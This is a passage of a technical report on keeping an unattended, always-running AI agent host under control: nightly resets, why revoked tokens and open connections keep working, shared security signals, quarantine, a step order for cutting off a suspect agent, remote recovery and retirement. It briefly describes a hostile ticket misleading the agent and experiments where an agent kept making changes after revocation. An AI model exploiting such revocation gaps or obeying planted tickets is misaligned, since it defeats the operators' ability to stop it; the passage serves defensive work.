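A reset's main advantage is that it works even if nobody has noticed the intrusion, which is especially valuable on an unattended machine. Thoughtworks advises OpenClaw's users to treat the host as disposable and assume that an attacker will compromise it. An owner who does this doesn't need to find every altered file, because the reset removes them all.

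One reason to run an agent continuously is that some work doesn't fit into one session. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes infrastructure that keeps agents running for days and lets them save intermediate results. An agent that waits two days for a person's approval needs a record of what it asked. A record of a customer's previous bug can also keep an agent from repeating a fix that failed.

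Forgetting everything creates a security problem of its own. If the ticket host had no record of the tickets it had already handled, it would read the same hostile ticket in every run. Suppose the ticket misleads the model 5% of the time and each attempt is independent. Over 20 runs in a day, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A record marked "handled, rejected" keeps the chance at 5%. The reset also works only if the pool's standard image is clean. If an attacker altered that image, their changes would return on every machine after every reset.

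Cost matters less for the ticket host than for most agents because the company already owns the server. AI Central reported that Managed Agents, Anthropic's cloud service, cost eight cents per session-hour when it launched in April, so two hours a day would cost 16 cents plus the model's usual charges. But the company would have to give a machine in Anthropic's cloud access to its customer database, which the present design avoids.

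Much of the disagreement stems from differences in how much an agent needs to remember. A personal assistant is useful largely because it accumulates months of loosely organised notes, and any reset that removes a planted instruction risks losing the other notes too. Its owner therefore has to compensate with narrower permissions and more approvals. The ticket host's agent needs only a table of handled tickets and a few notes on each customer. The company can keep those in a separate store, give the agent a new container for every run and rebuild the host each night, so that only the server, its TPM and that small store persist from one day to the next.

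## How is access withdrawn when nobody is at the machine?

The nightly rebuild may remove an intruder from the ticket host, but not before 03:00. If an administrator notices at 10:00 that the agent is putting customer records in its pull requests, the company can't wait 17 hours, and nobody is there to unplug the server. The administrator can disable the agent's account remotely, which stops the agent from getting new credentials but may not stop what it is already doing.

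An access token can still work after the account is disabled, because a service usually checks a JWT's signature and expiry date without contacting the server that issued it. In Microsoft's Entra directory, an access token that an attacker already holds works for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the user's account and revokes its refresh tokens, according to the security company ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026).

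Open connections can last even longer. A database may check the agent's credential only when a connection opens. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, narrowing an inbound rule doesn't interrupt a connection that the firewall is already tracking. On Huawei's cloud, changes to outbound rules apply only to new connections (Huawei Cloud's *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect*). A gateway may also cache an earlier decision to admit the agent instead of repeating the check for every call.

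Any work the agent has already handed to other systems also continues after the agent stops. On the ticket host, this includes the automated tests that each pull request starts on the company's build system. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that cancelling a task, ending a process and revoking a token can each leave queued jobs or separately issued credentials behind. In their small test suite, an action scheduled earlier still went through when they only cancelled the task or only withdrew the permission at its source. It failed once the service carrying out the action also refused the old permission.

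### How long a withdrawal can take

For tokens, the worst case is a simple sum:

longest delay = detection time + signal time + remaining token life

Detection time runs from the start of the misuse until somebody orders the withdrawal. Signal time runs from that order until the authorisation server stops issuing tokens. A token's remaining life is longest if the server issued it just before the order arrived. Suppose the ticket host's company needs 30 minutes to detect the misuse and 5 minutes to deliver the order.

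| Credential | Detection | Signal | Remaining life | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 30 min | 5 min | 60 min | 95 min |
| Five-minute token | 30 min | 5 min | 5 min | 40 min |
| Five-minute token, with an open connection that nobody re-checks | 30 min | 5 min | Until the connection closes | No fixed limit |

The 03:00 restart would normally close such a connection, so one that opened just after a restart could last almost 24 hours. An intruder who can block the restart could keep the connection open indefinitely. The database service should therefore close each connection when its token expires, which brings the longest delay back to 40 minutes.

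With five-minute tokens, detection accounts for three quarters of the delay in withdrawing access, so faster alarms would help more than one-minute tokens, which would save only 4 more minutes.

Agents work quickly, so a delay of only minutes can also understate the damage. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), which treats late revocation as a problem of outdated stored data, gives an example of an agent that has already made 47 unauthorised calls. The ticket host's cap on database lookups limits this damage. The order arrives after 35 minutes, before the next run can start, so a thief with either kind of token gets at most one run's 15 lookups.

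### Letting credentials lapse or checking their status

The simplest way to withdraw access is to stop renewing credentials and let the current ones expire. No message has to reach the database or the broker.

The drawback is that every host depends on the authorisation server that issues its tokens. Suppose a company has 100 hosts whose agents run continuously, and each host holds four tokens and replaces each one halfway through its life. With one-hour tokens, the server gets 800 requests an hour and can be down for 30 minutes before any agent loses access. With five-minute tokens, it gets 9,600 requests an hour, and a 10-minute outage stops all 100 agents. If services accepted expired tokens during an outage, an attacker could keep access by causing an outage.

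Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks" (quoted by ERNW). Shorter lifetimes affect the ticket host less because it needs new tokens for each run anyway, and a 10-minute outage would disrupt at most one run.

A service can instead check a token with the authorisation server each time it receives one, which OAuth calls introspection. Entra doesn't offer this because Microsoft considers an extra query for every call too much overhead. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) argues that the extra delay is usually acceptable in return for fast revocation. The delay is clearly acceptable for the ticket host's 300 lookups a day. But if the authorisation server is down, the service must either refuse every request or accept tokens it can't check.

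OAuth also has a standard way to report a token as revoked, but the report goes only to the authorisation server. A service that checks tokens without contacting that server does not receive the report. Services could instead regularly download a list of revoked tokens, though they would miss any revocation made since the last download. Such lists exist for certificates, but according to ERNW, a draft that proposed one for OAuth tokens expired without becoming a standard.

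Temporary credentials in Amazon's cloud can't be revoked, but Amazon checks their permissions at every request, so an administrator can make them useless by changing those permissions (AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*). The ticket host's database service could cut off the agent in a similar way by looking up its current status before each query.

### Shared security signals

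The OpenID Shared Signals Framework lets one system notify others of a security event as it happens. The OpenID Foundation approved the final version in September 2025. The sender signs each message and either pushes it to the receiver or holds it until the receiver requests it. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), a companion standard, defines the events, which include revoked sessions, changed credentials, devices that no longer meet company rules and changes in risk level. The profile covers "robotic" users as well as people.

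If the signal reaches the database service itself, the service can refuse the agent's token at once. The token's remaining life then no longer adds to the delay, which is at most 35 minutes.

But the *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) lets each deployment decide whether a receiver must act on an event or may treat it as information only. The *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a July 2026 draft, requires a product to support only one of three uses: ending sessions, reporting changed credentials or reporting device compliance. A gateway could therefore meet the profile's requirements and still not end the agent's session when it receives an event calling for that.

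Microsoft's implementation has patchy coverage. ERNW requested tokens for Microsoft services and found support in 33 of the 740 it could check. It found no sign of support in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secret store. Where signals worked, SharePoint and Teams usually cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to 5 minutes. These times are rough because ERNW measured each combination of service and event only three times.

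Because Microsoft relies on signals, it lets some of these tokens live for up to 28 hours. Someone who steals a token without triggering a signal could keep access for up to 28 hours instead of 90 minutes. Using signals along with short token lifetimes is safer than using them as a replacement.

Coverage is even narrower for programs. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature supports only requests to Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's general interface to company data, and excludes managed identities, the accounts that Azure creates and maintains for programs. Where the feature works, an administrator can mark a program's account as compromised with one command, and Entra revokes its access, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026).

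A revocation signal can also get lost after it appears to have been delivered. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, set up eight gateways that cached an agent's permissions and two receivers that each passed revocations to four of them. They blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver accepted and stored every revocation, but its four gateways still let through all 112 calls sent to them, out of 225 in total. The result was the same in all 30 rounds. The 112 calls are about half the total because the experiment cut off half the gateways, so the share doesn't show how often such faults occur in practice.

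In another test, an agent chose its own next steps after each reply. With the fault, it made 145 changes to files and databases after the revocation. With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 31 of its later calls. The company should therefore treat a withdrawal as complete only when every service has confirmed it and a test call with the old credential fails.

### Network quarantine

Quarantine cuts a host off from everything except the systems that can repair it. For the ticket host, the exceptions are the four servers it is already allowed to reach before the agent starts, plus the office's Tang servers.

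The company should let the host keep renewing its machine certificate during quarantine. Otherwise the certificate would expire within a day, and the company would lose its repair path to the host. If someone has stolen the server, there is nothing to repair, so the company should revoke the certificate and block the host at the Tang servers.

The gateway also has to drop connections that are already open. An answer on Amazon's support forum, *How to isolate an EC2 instance?*, describes a workaround for Amazon's cloud firewall. The administrator moves the machine to a group that permits all traffic, which makes the firewall stop tracking existing connections, and then deletes the group's rules. This cuts everything off but briefly opens the machine to all traffic.

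*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry hardware, which monitors agents from outside the host, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. That speed helps only with violations that a machine can recognise. It would make little difference if a person needed 30 minutes to notice a suspicious pull request.

| Method | When access ends | Main weakness |
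|---|---|---|
| Let credentials lapse | When the current one expires | An issuer outage stops every host |
| Ask the issuer about each token | At the next request | An issuer outage affects every request |
| Revocation list | When the service next downloads it | No adopted standard for OAuth tokens |
| Shared signals | Usually within seconds or minutes | Many services don't receive or obey them |
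| Network quarantine | When the gateway drops the connections | A token copied to another computer may still work |

### The order of steps for a suspect host

1. **Cut the task permissions.** The authorisation server closes the current run and refuses new ones. The database service and broker reject every token with that run number.
2. **Cut the agent's identity.** An administrator deletes the agent's SPIRE entry, and the gateway, vault and authorisation server block its name, because its one-hour certificate may still be valid.
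3. **Quarantine the host.** The gateway and the office router drop all connections outside the repair path.
4. **Save the evidence.** The management server pauses the nightly rebuild, and investigators copy the logs, the disk, the agent's notes and, if possible, the memory.
5. **Stop the work already sent out.** Engineers cancel the automated tests, close the agent's pull requests and check who has read them.

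Removing the agent's permissions comes before cutting off its network access, since quarantine doesn't affect a token that a thief has copied to another computer. Disabling the agent's identity has to follow quickly, because an intruder who still had it could request new tokens. On Amazon's cloud, the standard way to revoke old sessions doesn't block sessions started afterwards, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*.

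One argument for starting with the network instead is that an intruder who sees requests fail may begin deleting files, and quarantine takes away their remote control. The company can largely avoid this choice by preparing one command that carries out the first three steps within seconds.

Shutting down an agent can trigger other actions. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, and advises disabling that task before stopping the agent. The ticket host could have a similar problem if it has a protected timer that restarts it when attestation results stop arriving. A quarantine that blocked the checking server would then restart the host and erase its memory before anyone could copy it.

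*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining harmful material and recording what it influenced before deleting anything. On the ticket host, engineers should therefore trace what a planted note influenced before they delete it. These steps cannot take back customer records that somebody has already copied from a pull request.

### Bringing the host back without a visit

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found a clear account of recovery or rollback in only 2 of 63 public descriptions of agent systems, although some of the other systems may have unpublished procedures.

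For the ticket host, recovery could go like this:

1. The company fixes the flaw that let the intruder in.
2. The management server orders a restart. If the compromised system refuses, the checking server stops sending attestation results, and the protected timer forces one. A remotely controlled power socket would also work.
3. Protected startup code installs a clean, signed copy of the operating system and agent program.
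4. The TPM generates new keys, and the host enrols again with its factory certificate. The enrolment server checks the serial number and the boot measurements.
5. An administrator approves the enrolment, from home if necessary, and the company revokes the old machine certificate.
6. The company replaces every secret that the old system could read.
7. The agent gets its identity back, along with the notes that an engineer has checked. It may only read tickets at first, and regains database lookups and pull requests after several normal runs.

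Without the approval in step 5, a host that the company had just cut off could enrol again by itself.

This process needs sound firmware and a working TPM. If the measurements show altered firmware that the host can't replace, somebody has to go to the office.

### Owners, logs and retirement

All these steps need a person who knows what the host does and has the authority to switch it off. Figures on how often such a person exists come mostly from companies that sell identity products. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites a CyberArk survey of 2,600 security decision-makers in which identity teams were responsible for only 44% of machine identities, though other teams may be responsible for the rest. It also cites Veza, which found that ungoverned permissions rose from 5% to 28% of all permissions in a year among the systems it measured. Veza's customers may not be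 typical.

Shared API keys make access harder to withdraw, even when an owner exists. Nearly half of organisations use them for their agents, according to figures from Otsuka and colleagues. Revoking a shared key stops every agent that uses it, so an administrator may hesitate, and can't tell from the logs which agent misused the key.

The ticket host and its agent should each have a named owner and a deputy. Entra Diff's *Authenticate Application Id* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that individual users and programs can own an agent identity, but groups cannot. Somebody must therefore transfer the role when an owner leaves the company, and the agent should stop if nobody accepts it.

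*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording each agent's owner, permitted tools and model, and giving it one of four states. For the ticket host's agent, they could mean the following:

| State | What the agent may do | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | Nothing yet | Its owner and approved tools |
| Active | Its scheduled runs | Logs of every run |
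| Suspended | Nothing, until the owner restores it | Its notes, settings and logs |
| Retired | Nothing, permanently | Its logs and its name, which no other agent may reuse |

The logs must be kept on another machine, since an intruder with administrator rights on the host could rewrite any stored there. The authorisation server, database service and broker should each record the agent's name, the run number and, if the agent used another person's authority, that person's name. Kasselman and colleagues also require logs that reveal tampering and record each decision to grant access and each withdrawal of it.

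To retire the ticket host, the company removes its identity from every system that accepts it. The company deletes the SPIRE entry, the agent's registration at the authorisation server, its vault permissions, its gateway rules and the code repository's app, then tests that each old credential fails. Suspending all this access for 30 days before deleting it would show whether another system still depends on the agent. The company also wipes the disk and clears the TPM before selling the server. The factory identity remains after both steps, so the company must also remove the serial number from the enrolment server's list, or the buyer could enrol the machine in the company's network.
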